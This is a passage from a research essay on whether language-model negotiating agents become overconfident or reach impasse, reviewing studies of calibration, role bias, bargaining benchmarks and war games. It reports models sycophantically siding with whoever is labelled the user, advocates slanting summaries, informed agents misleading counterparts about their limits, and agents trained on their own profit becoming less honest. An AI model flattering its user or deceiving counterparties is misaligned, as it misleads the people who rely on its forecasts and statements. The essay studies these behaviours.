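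The forecasts were still informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The model had also selected the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or better. That selection favors problems whose chances of success it overestimated, so its forecasts for randomly chosen problems might be less biased. A firm that sues only when its agent forecasts a good chance of winning would be selecting cases in the same way.

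### Why knowing facts is not enough

A model that is well calibrated about facts may still be badly calibrated about contests. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues asked people and chatbots to predict their own performance on several tasks, including answering trivia, forecasting football games and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups were too optimistic beforehand. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, but the chatbots generally did not. Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

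Oppenheimer points out that a chatbot asked for the population of London could search the web, answer correctly and be rightly confident. A search can't reveal how a judge will rule next month. A negotiating agent also can't always decline to answer, as a model can on a factual test, because it needs some estimate of what a trial is worth before it can accept or reject an offer.

The outcome of a contest also depends on the opponent. An agent may correctly judge that its own arguments are strong but fail to consider that its opponent's are strong too. The people who took Colzani and Santos-Pinto's easy quiz made this mistake when they assumed they had beaten the others. A test of factual knowledge would not detect it, because the right answer to a factual question doesn't depend on how well others do.

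Both sides' small errors also add up. A model that overrates its chances by 15 percentage points might look tolerably calibrated on its own, and far better calibrated than ChatGPT was on the mathematics problems. But if both sides use such a model, their errors produce a gap of 0.30, which cancels the whole saving from avoiding a trial.

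## Does an assigned role change how a language model weighs the evidence?

A model has a self-serving bias if its private forecast of a verdict shifts when only the side it represents changes. For example, it might give the plaintiff a 60% chance of winning on average when representing the plaintiff, and 45% when representing the defendant. High confidence in a debate doesn't prove that a model's side distorted its reading of the evidence.

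Bias from an assigned role makes settlement harder only if it changes the forecast that determines what the agent will accept. An agent can argue one side without changing its forecast, just as a good lawyer can write a confident brief and still warn the client that the case is weak.

### Siding with the user

The closest published experiment, in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), tested the effect of changing only the labels on two parties' accounts of a dispute. It used 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and child custody, each presented as two accounts of the same facts, one from each party's point of view. The model saw both accounts in full, one labeled "my side" and the other "their side", and had to answer in one word which party it would side with.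 The experimenters then swapped the labels, and also the order of the accounts.

Christian and Mazor found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to favor whichever party was labeled the user, even when the content of the dispute stayed the same. They measured each model's preference in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it would choose a given party. Making that party the user raised the log-odds by an average of 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen. A rise of 9.3 is enough to take a model from a 1% chance of choosing a party to a 99% chance. Qwen leaned toward the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned the other way in a minority of them.

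Prompt instructions did not make the models impartial. GPT-4.1 still favored the user when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When instructed not to be sycophantic, it favored the other party instead. Qwen favored the user heavily under every instruction.

A model with a slight preference may still be almost certain which word it will print, so these log-odds exaggerate how one-sided its view of the dispute is and can't be read as forecasts. The question also came from one of the parties, and the model may have been flattering that party without misreading the evidence. Still, a negotiating agent's user is normally the party it represents, so if two firms each asked such a model whether they were in the right, it would probably tell both that they were.

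### Summaries written for one side

People who have a side tend to remember and stress the evidence that helps it. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) looked for a similar tendency in 1,600 AI-written summaries of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each summarized every criminal case four times, as a judge, a prosecutor, a defense attorney and with no role. In the private-law cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defense attorney.

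Other models then listed the facts in each decision, marked which ones helped or hurt the defendant (or the plaintiff in private law), and checked which facts each summary included. Cho and colleagues scored each summary by subtracting the percentage of unfavorable facts it included from the percentage of favorable ones. A summary with 40% of the favorable facts and 35% of the unfavorable ones would score 5 points. They did the same for the court's legal reasoning.

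The table compares the average scores of opposing roles. The ranges arise because two different models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, served as evaluators.

| Roles compared | Difference in facts | Difference in legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Defense attorney minus prosecutor | 1.1 to 2.2 points | 6.8 to 6.9 points |
| Plaintiff's attorney minus respondent's attorney | 1.6 to 2.5 points | −2.4 to 0.6 points |

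The assigned role had a small effect on which facts the summaries included. In private law cases, which are closer to the lawsuit between the two firms, it had no consistent effect on which reasoning they included. In criminal cases, summaries written with no role leaned further toward the defendant on the facts than those written in the role of defense attorney.

Three people with Swiss legal training, who read summaries of ten of the cases, noticed a much bigger difference. They judged all of o1's defense-attorney summaries of criminal cases favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Since the choice of facts hardly changed, most of the slant probably came from how the models framed and argued the case. The prompts had called for this, instructing attorneys to present the arguments that would help their client and to answer the other side's likely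 objections.

Cho and colleagues conclude that models favor their role's side even when told to be balanced, but their evidence is weak. Only the judge and the prosecutor received that instruction. The prosecutor's summaries were 1 to 3 points less favorable to the defense than the judge's, a difference no larger than the typical variation between evaluation methods. None of the attorneys' prompts included that instruction, so the study can't show whether an advocate would follow it.

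The models also had nothing to forecast, because each decision already stated who had won. But one-sided summaries could lead to one-sided forecasts. An agent working on a long case may condense the file into notes and later rely on the notes alone. If it wrote them as an advocate, its forecast would rest on evidence it had already filtered. Cho and colleagues warn that small biases can grow when a summary feeds later steps of an agent's work.

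### When the model gets a share

Assigning people a side also changes what they think is fair. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same happens to models, using problems from Herreiner and Puppe's 2007 study of people. In the two problems discussed here, three people each assign points to four items, and the model has to find the fairest division. The model was an outsider in some prompts and one of the three recipients in others. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

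| Model | Recipient | Recipient's points in the model's most common answer as an outsider | Points when the model was that recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Third person, problem B | 52 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | Third person, problem A | 43 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Third person, problem A | 43 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Second person, problem A | 93 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | Second person, problem B | 60 | 20 |

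The same model could favor itself in one role and give up most of its share in another. Claude's sacrifice in problem A didn't help anyone. It left unassigned an item worth 20 points to itself and no more than 3 to either of the others. For Llama 3, the fourth model in the study, the most common proposal was the same whether or not it was a recipient.

This pattern doesn't look like self-interest. Some of it may be noise, since GPT-4o's most common answer never made up more than 43% of its responses. Irrelevant changes in the prompt also had large effects. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the three people in problem A in a different order, Claude gave its usual answer 73 percentage points less often. The people in the original study showed no clear tendency to favor themselves in these problems either, unlike the students in the motorcycle experiments. All four models date from 2024, and newer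 ones might be more consistent.

### When the facts contradict the role

Models do not always argue the side they are assigned. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a system that uses three AI advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, to assess political statements. Each advocate read a fact-check of the statement, scored the statement's factual quality from −2 to +2 and explained its assessment. A separate model then judged whether the explanation attacked the statement, defended it or stayed neutral.

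Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the critical advocate in 150 runs. It always stayed critical when it scored a statement at −2, did so 78% of the time at −1, and never did in the 56 runs where it gave a score of zero or higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the charitable advocate, always defended statements it scored above zero and never defended those it scored at −1. Mistral Large, in the same role, defended 31% of the English statements it scored at −1.

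This suggests that clear facts can override a role, but the advocates assigned the factual scores themselves. A model biased against a statement may both give it a low score and criticize it, so the two would match whatever the facts were. The instructions also contributed, because the charitable advocate's original prompt said that fact-checks always took priority over the role. When Dietrich rewrote the prompt to ask for the valid core of a statement even if the fact-check contradicted it, Claude's overall compliance rose from 10% to 39%.

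A disputed lawsuit has no fact-check to settle who is right. Research evidence is divided on some of Dietrich's statements, and Mistral kept to the charitable role in 79% of runs on these, more often than on the other English statements. If that holds more widely, roles will influence models most in close cases, which are also the cases most likely to go to trial in Priest and Klein's model.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, found little sign that models copy the related human habit of *motivated reasoning* (processing information to reach a conclusion one already wants). They repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one of the original experiments, telling people that they would have to justify their party affiliation made them more likely to agree with their party about an energy law.

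The models' opinions did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues scored how closely each model's ranking of the experimental conditions matched the human ranking, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The highest score for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were below 0.35. Many models also refused to give opinions, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be analyzed in all four experiments.

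A model with no party has no affiliation to defend, which may be why these cues did not produce the human pattern. Giving some models demographic profiles in one experiment did not produce it either. But Pate and colleagues note that other researchers have found motivated reasoning in models with assigned personas. An agent with a client is more like those models, because its instructions specify whose interests to pursue.

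### How to rerun the motorcycle experiment

Assigning people a side changes how they weigh the evidence and therefore what they forecast, and the gap between the two sides' forecasts makes impasse more likely. Models have shown parts of the first step. They side with the user when only a label changes, and they slant their summaries when a prompt asks them to argue. Nobody appears to have tested whether a role alone changes a model's private forecast of a verdict.

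In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) had GPT-4o act as the judge in a war-crimes case that Spamann and Klöhn had previously given to human judges and law students. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant was and how strong the precedent was. GPT-4o behaved more like the students, who followed precedent more than the judges did and were less swayed by sympathy. The same approach would work for models assigned the role of a party to the case.

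The original motorcycle file would be a poor choice, because many publications describe the case and a model may have learned the award in training. Researchers would need new files, preferably from real cases decided after the models' training ended. Each model would forecast the award in every case as the plaintiff's lawyer, as the defendant's lawyer and with no role. The forecast with no role would show whether one or both sides were too hopeful.

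Babcock and colleagues varied whether people learned their side before or after reading the file. With models, researchers could separate the stages more finely.

| Order of the prompt | What a gap between the two sides' forecasts would show |
|---|---|
| Role, file, forecast | The role affects the forecast at some stage |
| File, role, forecast | The role affects the forecast even after a neutral reading |
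| File, forecast, role, new forecast | The role changes a forecast that the model has already stated |

The middle row works because most language models process each word using only the text up to that point. If the role comes after the file, the plaintiff's agent and the defendant's agent have processed the file identically. A model that reasons at length before answering can reread the evidence once it knows its side, so researchers should also test it with that reasoning turned off. Comparing the last two rows would also separate the effect of a neutral reading from that of a written estimate, which the human experiment could not do.

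The wording of the role matters as well. "You represent the motorcyclist" assigns a side, while "make the strongest case for the motorcyclist" tells the model to advocate, and it might carry that instruction over into its forecast. In some runs, researchers could have the agent write a demand letter before forecasting, to test whether arguing a case makes it more confident. In others, they could tell it that an independent analyst, not the client, will read the forecast. If the gap then shrank, part of it was probably due to the agent flattering the client.

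It is inexpensive to collect enough forecasts from a model to detect a small bias. If the forecasts varied as much as those of Stark and Milyavsky's law students, about 380 from each side would measure the gap between the two sides' average forecasts on a $150,000 claim with a standard error of $2,500, small enough to detect a bias of 5% of the claim. But hundreds of forecasts about one accident reveal little about other disputes, so using more case files matters more than repeating the same one.

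A role effect as large as the students' would still leave most deals possible. In the $100,000 lawsuit with $30,000 in trial costs, a gap of 5% of the claim equals a sixth of the saving from settling, and a gap of 15%, as in the 1993 experiment, equals half. Apart from this effect, two copies of one model reading the same file may disagree much less than two students would. If so, a role effect of that size would seldom be enough to send them to trial.

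## How often do language-model negotiators fail to agree?

Strong language models almost always reach a deal when they bargain over prices and know what they will get without one. In the main part of their supply-contract experiment, Liang and Xu had nine models negotiate with copies of themselves 2,160 times, and all but 24 of these negotiations (98.9%) ended in a deal. They also paired different models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in another 1,920 negotiations, all of which ended in a deal.

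The seller in this game could make a product for 30 a unit and the buyer could resell it for 60, so a profitable contract always existed. The buyer knew whether demand would be around 80 units or around 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. They took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

The models took more than twice as many rounds as the game's theoretical solution requires. In that solution, a buyer who moves first proposes a contract that reveals the level of demand, and the seller accepts at once. A seller who moves first proposes a contract that a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer that ends the talks. Model sellers instead opened with 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand. That quantity suited neither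 level, so more haggling followed.

The surplus lost to this delay depended on the penalty for each extra round, which Liang and Xu announced to both agents. When each side lost 10% a round, the average negotiation produced 95% of the best possible surplus before the penalty and 75% after it. When the seller lost 10% a round and the buyer 60%, the average was 95% before the penalty and 61% after it.

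Failure to agree reduced the surplus much less. Leaving delay aside, the models fell 4.6 percentage points short of the best possible surplus. Poor contract terms, such as the wrong quantity, accounted for 2.9 of those points, missed deals for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6.

The weakest models were more likely to accept a bad contract than to miss a good one. Two models that answer without reasoning first, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accepted most of the loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini did so in 36% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%, compared with 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason before answering. In about four out of five loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, despite instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money.

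The models also pressed their advantages less than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. Overconfidence led to impasse among the human bargainers in Lausanne by raising what they thought they deserved. Agents that accept a more even split when they could demand more show little sign of that problem.

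Different habits of dividing the surplus did not cause impasses either. When bargaining with copies of themselves, Alibaba's models gave the buyer 70% of the surplus on average, Google's 50% and OpenAI's 40%. All 1,440 negotiations between the three companies' best models still ended in agreement, whereas the learning algorithms of Stastny and colleagues clashed over what counts as a fair split.

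### Missed deals, bad deals and wrong beliefs

A deal rate is a poor measure of judgment, because accepting a bad deal raises it and refusing one lowers it. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that scores different errors separately. Each of thirteen models haggled over a price in the same 1,800 negotiations. The opponent was a program with a hidden price limit, degree of urgency and style (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules determined the program's offers, and a language model only put them into words.

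Because the researchers knew the program's limit, they knew whether a deal was possible. In a third of the negotiations, no deal was possible because the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. A *missed deal* was a negotiation that ended without agreement when both sides could have gained from one. A *wrongful deal* was an agreement reached when no price could have suited both sides. The models also stated their beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and style, and the researchers scored how far those beliefs were from the truth, with 0 meaning no error.

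| Negotiator | Deals made when a deal was possible | Share of surplus captured | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 0.271 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Simple rule, conceding 30% | 99.9% | 39% | not applicable |
| Simple rule, conceding 1% | 92.2% | 27% | not applicable |

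The simple rules gave up a fixed share of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer.

GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the possible deals, while the other 12 models each missed at most 5%. Qwen3.6-Plus made one wrongful deal in 600 negotiations, and no other model made any. The program never went beyond its own limit, so an agent only had to compare the price with the agent's own limit to avoid wrongful deals.

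The small number of missed deals is less impressive because the opposing program moved toward its own limit as the talks went on. Even the rule that conceded 1% at a time made 92% of the possible deals against it. An opponent that conceded as slowly as that rule would have been a harder test.

In another version of the test, the models ran a business with costs to cover. GPT-4o-mini walked away from 66% of these negotiations and lost money on a third of the deals it made. It was both too cautious and too careless, and the deal rate alone would not show this.

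Accurate beliefs did not guarantee good results. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error but captured less of the surplus than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest. The leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds of talks. All 13 models did worse when the program's messages contained honest clues about its style than when they didn't. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

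To test whether wrong beliefs were lowering the models' earnings, the researchers gave some models accurate information about the program's hidden traits. In one version, they gave the model the correct probabilities for those traits in each round, calculated from the conversation so far. In another, they told it the actual traits. They then measured how far each kind of help closed the gap between the model's usual earnings and those of a mathematically optimal strategy.

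Giving the models the correct probabilities closed 18% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with them. Revealing the actual traits helped the strong models far more, closing a further 53% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and 82% for Grok. The strong models mainly struggled to bargain under uncertainty, and better-calibrated beliefs helped little with that. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from full information, so its problem was acting on what it knew.

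An agent's forecasts can still matter. The beliefs in this test were about the other side's limit, and they affect how hard an agent should push. A forecast of a verdict, however, helps set the agent's own limit, and most of these agents almost never broke their own limits. An equally disciplined agent that overrates its chances at trial will refuse every settlement that falls short of its inflated forecast.

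### When three in ten negotiations fail

Impasses were much more common in a competition where people wrote the agents' instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries and had their agents negotiate with each other in a round-robin tournament. About 30% of the 180,098 negotiations ended without a deal. The rate was 25% for negotiations over the price of a used table, 32% for the price of a used chair, 31% for an employment contract and 37% for a rental contract.

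Most of these impasses were probably bargaining failures. The instructions stated what each side would get without a deal, and every pair in an exercise played the same two roles, so the pairs that failed could have made the deals that others made. In the contract exercises, a pair that failed to agree scored a combined 1,000 points, while pairs that agreed scored about 4,300 on the employment contract and 5,500 on the rental contract.

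All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and differed only in their instructions, yet in the table exercise one agent reached a deal in 9% of its negotiations and another in 96%. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals in all four exercises, though they tended to get slightly worse terms.

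The researchers also blame dominance for impasses, but the evidence is weaker. In their regressions, dominance had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four exercises. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But talks may run long because the two sides are far apart, in which case the length doesn't cause the impasse.

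GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models might fail less often with the same instructions. But its weakness doesn't fully explain the failures. It made only 52% of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench, yet it agreed in at least 90% of the 240 negotiations it played against itself in Liang and Xu's study, which had 24 failures in total. Agreement rates therefore depend on the instructions and the opponent as well as the model.

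Liang and Xu gave all their models the same plain instructions. The competitors in Vaccaro and colleagues' study wanted to win, and after seeing their first results they made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, even though the scoring also rewarded leaving the other side satisfied. Vaccaro and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, which may have weakened a habit of compromise. Firms that write instructions for their own agents are in a similar position to the competitors, so when both principals want to win, their agents may reach agreement less often than 98.9% of the time.

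*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025) of fully automated negotiations between buyers' and sellers' agents in consumer markets. Some agents failed in other ways, by exceeding their budgets or accepting unreasonable deals, and performance differed greatly between models.

### Why hopeful opening offers paid off

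An agent that doesn't know the other side's limit can be too optimistic about it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied this with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, each of which played both the buyer and the seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they never traded, both earned nothing.

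The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's exact limit or only a range. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00. If the true figures are $1.80 and $2.60, a seller who knows both should be able to hold out for a price close to $2.60. A buyer who knows only the seller's range might open at $1.30, which the seller would never accept.

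Uninformed agents made first offers beyond the other side's true limit in 66% to 71% of trials, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. Yet for every model, between 97.5% and 100% of talks ended in a deal, whichever side was informed. The uninformed side also got more of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that the informed side will get most of it. Uninformed buyers captured 58% to 70% on average, depending on the model, and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%.

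The uninformed side did well because informed agents made less demanding opening offers and conceded more than agents did when both sides were informed, even though they often misled the other side about their limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that knowing a deal is possible makes an agent settle for it instead of holding out, so the other agent's ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position.

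The game made agreement easy, partly because a price of $2.10 was acceptable to every possible buyer and seller of rice. By contrast, no settlement would satisfy two litigants with forecasts of 70% and 30%. The models also played only against copies of themselves. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the same advantage for the uninformed side.

Cosentino and colleagues found similarly soft bargaining in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. When they gave the seller's agent a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's payoff rose and the seller's fell. Informed agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but they did not reliably get something valuable in return for their concessions. The final terms depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the agents valued.

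Starting an agent with high hopes works only while the other side's agent concedes easily, and conceding easily costs that side money. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical programs in the same bargaining games. The statistical programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, while the language models were more conservative. A very high rate of accepted offers can therefore mean that an agent asks for too little. In the screening example, the plaintiff likewise did best with a demand that failed half the time.

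Training agents to earn more may make them tougher negotiators who reach fewer deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won. When they trained only the buyer or only the seller, that side got better prices and became less honest. In one version, the trained seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer could profitably pay.

After one model was trained to play both roles against itself, with each role rewarded for its own profit, it closed fewer deals than the untrained model, even though a deal was possible every time. When one side knew more than the other, total welfare fell by up to 14% of the surplus. A completed deal in this game always shares out the whole surplus, so a 14% loss means about 14 more impasses in every 100 negotiations. The result comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off,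 but rewarding an agent for its own profit is an obvious way to train a commercial negotiator.

### Agreeing on a plan and ending with nothing

Agents can also agree on what to do and then fail to do it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent had private projects, for example one that turned three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The agents could send up to five messages each before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both scored zero. Each game lasted four rounds.

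The study used only problems that all three of its models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash) could solve alone when they knew both sides' projects. Even so, both agents scored zero in 15.7% of the 2,880 rounds. The rate was 6.9% when each agent could carry out its best plan without hurting the other, and 24.7% when their best plans conflicted most.

When copies of a model had conflicting goals, they ordered too much in 78% of rounds if they could not send messages, compared with about 31% if they could. Even with messages, they found the best joint plan in only a third of rounds.

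When their goals conflicted, two different models coordinated better than two copies of the same model. Claude and GPT-5 mini ordered too much in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% for two copies of Claude and 22.7% for two copies of GPT-5 mini. Two copies nearly have a common prior, but this doesn't ensure that they coordinate, and they may even reason their way to the same claim on the same resource.

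*When Plans Collide*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a game with the same design and divides the failures into three stages. Agents revealed too little about what they needed, stuck to proposals they had made before learning about the other side, and abandoned verbally agreed plans when it was time to act. Yao and colleagues add that pairs often chose an equal split when an unequal one would have earned more in total.

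These failures resemble mutual optimism in that both agents may order more than their share, each betting that the other will order less. But each is betting on the other's next move, and both know exactly what they will get if they lose the bet.

### Did the agents know what no deal was worth?

Forecasts can rule out every deal that both sides would accept only if the value of walking away depends on those forecasts. In the five experiments below, that value was a known number.

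| Study | Value of no deal | What the agents had to estimate | How often they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu | Zero | The level of demand (seller only) | 98.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero | The opponent's limit, urgency and style | 95% to 99.9% of possible deals for 12 models, 52% for GPT-4o-mini |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Zero | The other side's limit, unless they knew it | 97.5% to 100% before training |
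| Yao and colleagues | Zero | The other side's projects and orders | Orders fitted the supply in 84% of rounds |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | A stated price elsewhere, or 500 points | The other side's alternative and priorities | 63% to 75% |

Cosentino and colleagues also fixed the value of no deal at that of the worst contract an agent could sign, so almost any contract was better than none. The value of no deal was less certain in Anthropic's employee market. An owner who didn't sell kept the item and could tell the agent what it was worth. But an agent that turned down one offer might also get a better one from another colleague later in the week, and it had to estimate how likely that was. Failing to agree didn't lead to a fight, though, so an agent couldn't overestimate how well it would do in one.

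When an experimenter fixes the value of no deal, the agents' forecasts of how a fight would end don't affect whether a settlement is possible. In the lawsuit, the plaintiff's minimum is pJ − a, so a plaintiff that overestimates its chance p of winning demands more. If the prompt replaces pJ − a with a fixed number, the plaintiff's confidence no longer affects its minimum. A 98.9% agreement rate in a pricing game is therefore consistent with the models being as overconfident as the debaters.

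Liang and Xu set the value of walking away to zero so they could study bargaining without asking whether a threat to leave was credible. That suits a study of bargaining skill, but it removes the part of the problem that sends optimistic litigants to trial.

The high agreement rates are evidence against other causes of impasse, such as an inflated sense of what one deserves. The models were often too optimistic about the other side's limit, but this seldom prevented a deal because one side gave way. An agent that is too optimistic about a verdict, however, has less reason to give way, because it expects to do better by walking away.

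Even in ordinary commerce, agents often have to forecast what they could get elsewhere. Suppose a supplier has a machine that would be worth $100,000 to a factory. The supplier's agent estimates an 80% chance that another customer will pay $90,000, so it expects $72,000 from walking away and will accept no less. The factory's agent estimates a 70% chance of finding the same machine elsewhere for $50,000, so it expects to gain $35,000 from walking away and will pay no more than $65,000. This leaves no bargaining range. If both chances were really 50%, the supplier should accept anything above $45,000 and the factory should pay up to $75,000.

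Both negotiators might find a better partner, so their chances of doing so can add up to more than 100%, unlike two litigants' chances of winning. Two high estimates therefore don't prove that either side is wrong. To identify a bargaining failure here, a researcher would need to know what each side could actually have found elsewhere.

A small change to the existing games would test this. Researchers could replace the zero in Liang and Xu's prompts with evidence about other buyers and suppliers, and let each agent estimate what leaving is worth. A second group of agents would receive the correct value. If the first group reached an impasse more often when a deal was possible, the difference would measure how many impasses the agents' own estimates had caused. Forecasting errors would be easier to detect in a game that ends in a fight, because only one side can win.

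## What happens when failing to agree means a contest?

In experiments where failing to agree leads to a fight, language models have often chosen to fight. In one war game they turned down 13 of 14 peace offers, and in a set of simulated nuclear crises no model ever made a concession. These experiments are more like a litigant's choice between settling and going to trial than price bargaining is. But they are weak evidence of mutual optimism, because a player with accurate forecasts would often have had good reason to make the same choices.

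### Peace offers in a war game

In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models play 54 matches of a two-player war game. Each player has a base on its own half of a small grid, mines credits and uranium, and tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Players see only the area around their own units and buildings, and never learn how much uranium the other side has. They can also make three kinds of formal offer: peace, which ends the match as a draw; a ceasefire, which bans ordinary attacks for three turns; and an ultimatum, under which the other side surrenders.

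A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss nothing. A player that surrenders to an ultimatum gets half a point, and the player that issued it gets 3. If both players launch a bomb in the same turn, neither scores.

| Offer | Made | Accepted | Points for accepting | Refusing makes sense if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 14 | 1 | 1 | one in three |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 | 0.5 | one in six |
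| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 | none, since the match continues | no fixed figure |

A player whose chance of winning is w expects 3w points from fighting on. Peace is worth 1 point, so refusing it makes sense when w is more than 1/3. Two players who each correctly put their chance at 50% would expect 1.5 points from fighting, so both would refuse peace.

Settling the $100,000 lawsuit saves the two firms money, but peace in the war game leaves the two players with one point fewer between them, because a match with a winner is worth 3 points in total and a draw is worth 2. Both players can gain from peace only if each puts its own chance of winning at a third or less. Their estimates would then add up to no more than 67%, which is mutual pessimism. A draw would be worth more in total than fighting if the risk of mutual destruction exceeded one in three, but no match ended in mutual destruction.

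An accepted ultimatum is worth 3.5 points in total, half a point more than a fight, but the side that surrenders gets only half a point. It should therefore refuse unless it is almost certain to lose, and players often couldn't tell that they were losing. In 46 of the 54 matches, the winner launched a bomb that the loser could not have seen in advance. Threats also did little to show who was winning. Ricci searched the messages from the last four turns and found threatening or boastful words in 28% of the losers' and 27% of the winners'. Because information about uranium was private and bluffing carried no penalty, a player had little reason to believe an ultimatum.

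The refused ceasefires are even weaker evidence of optimism. A ceasefire doesn't stop a nuclear launch, though it makes one more expensive, so the pause helps whichever player is closer to having a bomb. Since almost every match has one winner and one loser, anything that improves one player's chances reduces the other's. Both players should want the same ceasefire only if they disagree about whom it helps, just as Alice and Bob would have to disagree to bet on their dice. The three accepted ceasefires are therefore stronger evidence of mutual optimism than the 43 refusals.

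The only accepted peace offer came in a match between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Building a bomb takes 25 units of uranium. DeepSeek had 24 and a working missile silo, while GLM had 11. DeepSeek claimed to have 25 and told GLM that it could take a draw or face defeat. GLM accepted, which was sensible for a player so far behind. DeepSeek's offer is harder to explain, because DeepSeek was probably about a turn away from being able to launch. By offering a draw, it gave up a likely 3 points for 1. It couldn't see GLM's uranium, so it may have been too pessimistic about its lead.

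The models did not state their chances of winning, but the public recordings of the matches could show whether they were too optimistic. Players who refused an ultimatum were too optimistic on average if they won less than one time in six. For players who refused peace, the threshold is one in three, but a result based on only 13 refused or ignored peace offers would be very uncertain. The models also played between 3 and 15 matches each against an uneven mix of opponents, and Ricci revised the rules several times along the way.

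The instructions may also explain some refusals. Each player's prompt began with an instruction to destroy the enemy base, and a model that took this literally would reject a draw whatever its chances of winning.

The game would be a better test if a draw gave each side 2 points. A player should then refuse peace only if it had more than a two-in-three chance of winning. Two players who cared only about points would both refuse only if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 133%.

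### Attacking before the other side does

Models can also end up fighting when nobody has formed a view about who would win. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period, every agent chose either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for an agent in this order:

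1. It attacks while the other agent does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other agent attacks.

All games stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but in most versions the agents did not know this.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no messages | 65% |
| Two agents who could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, no messages | 81.3% |
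| Two agents who knew there were ten periods | 100% |

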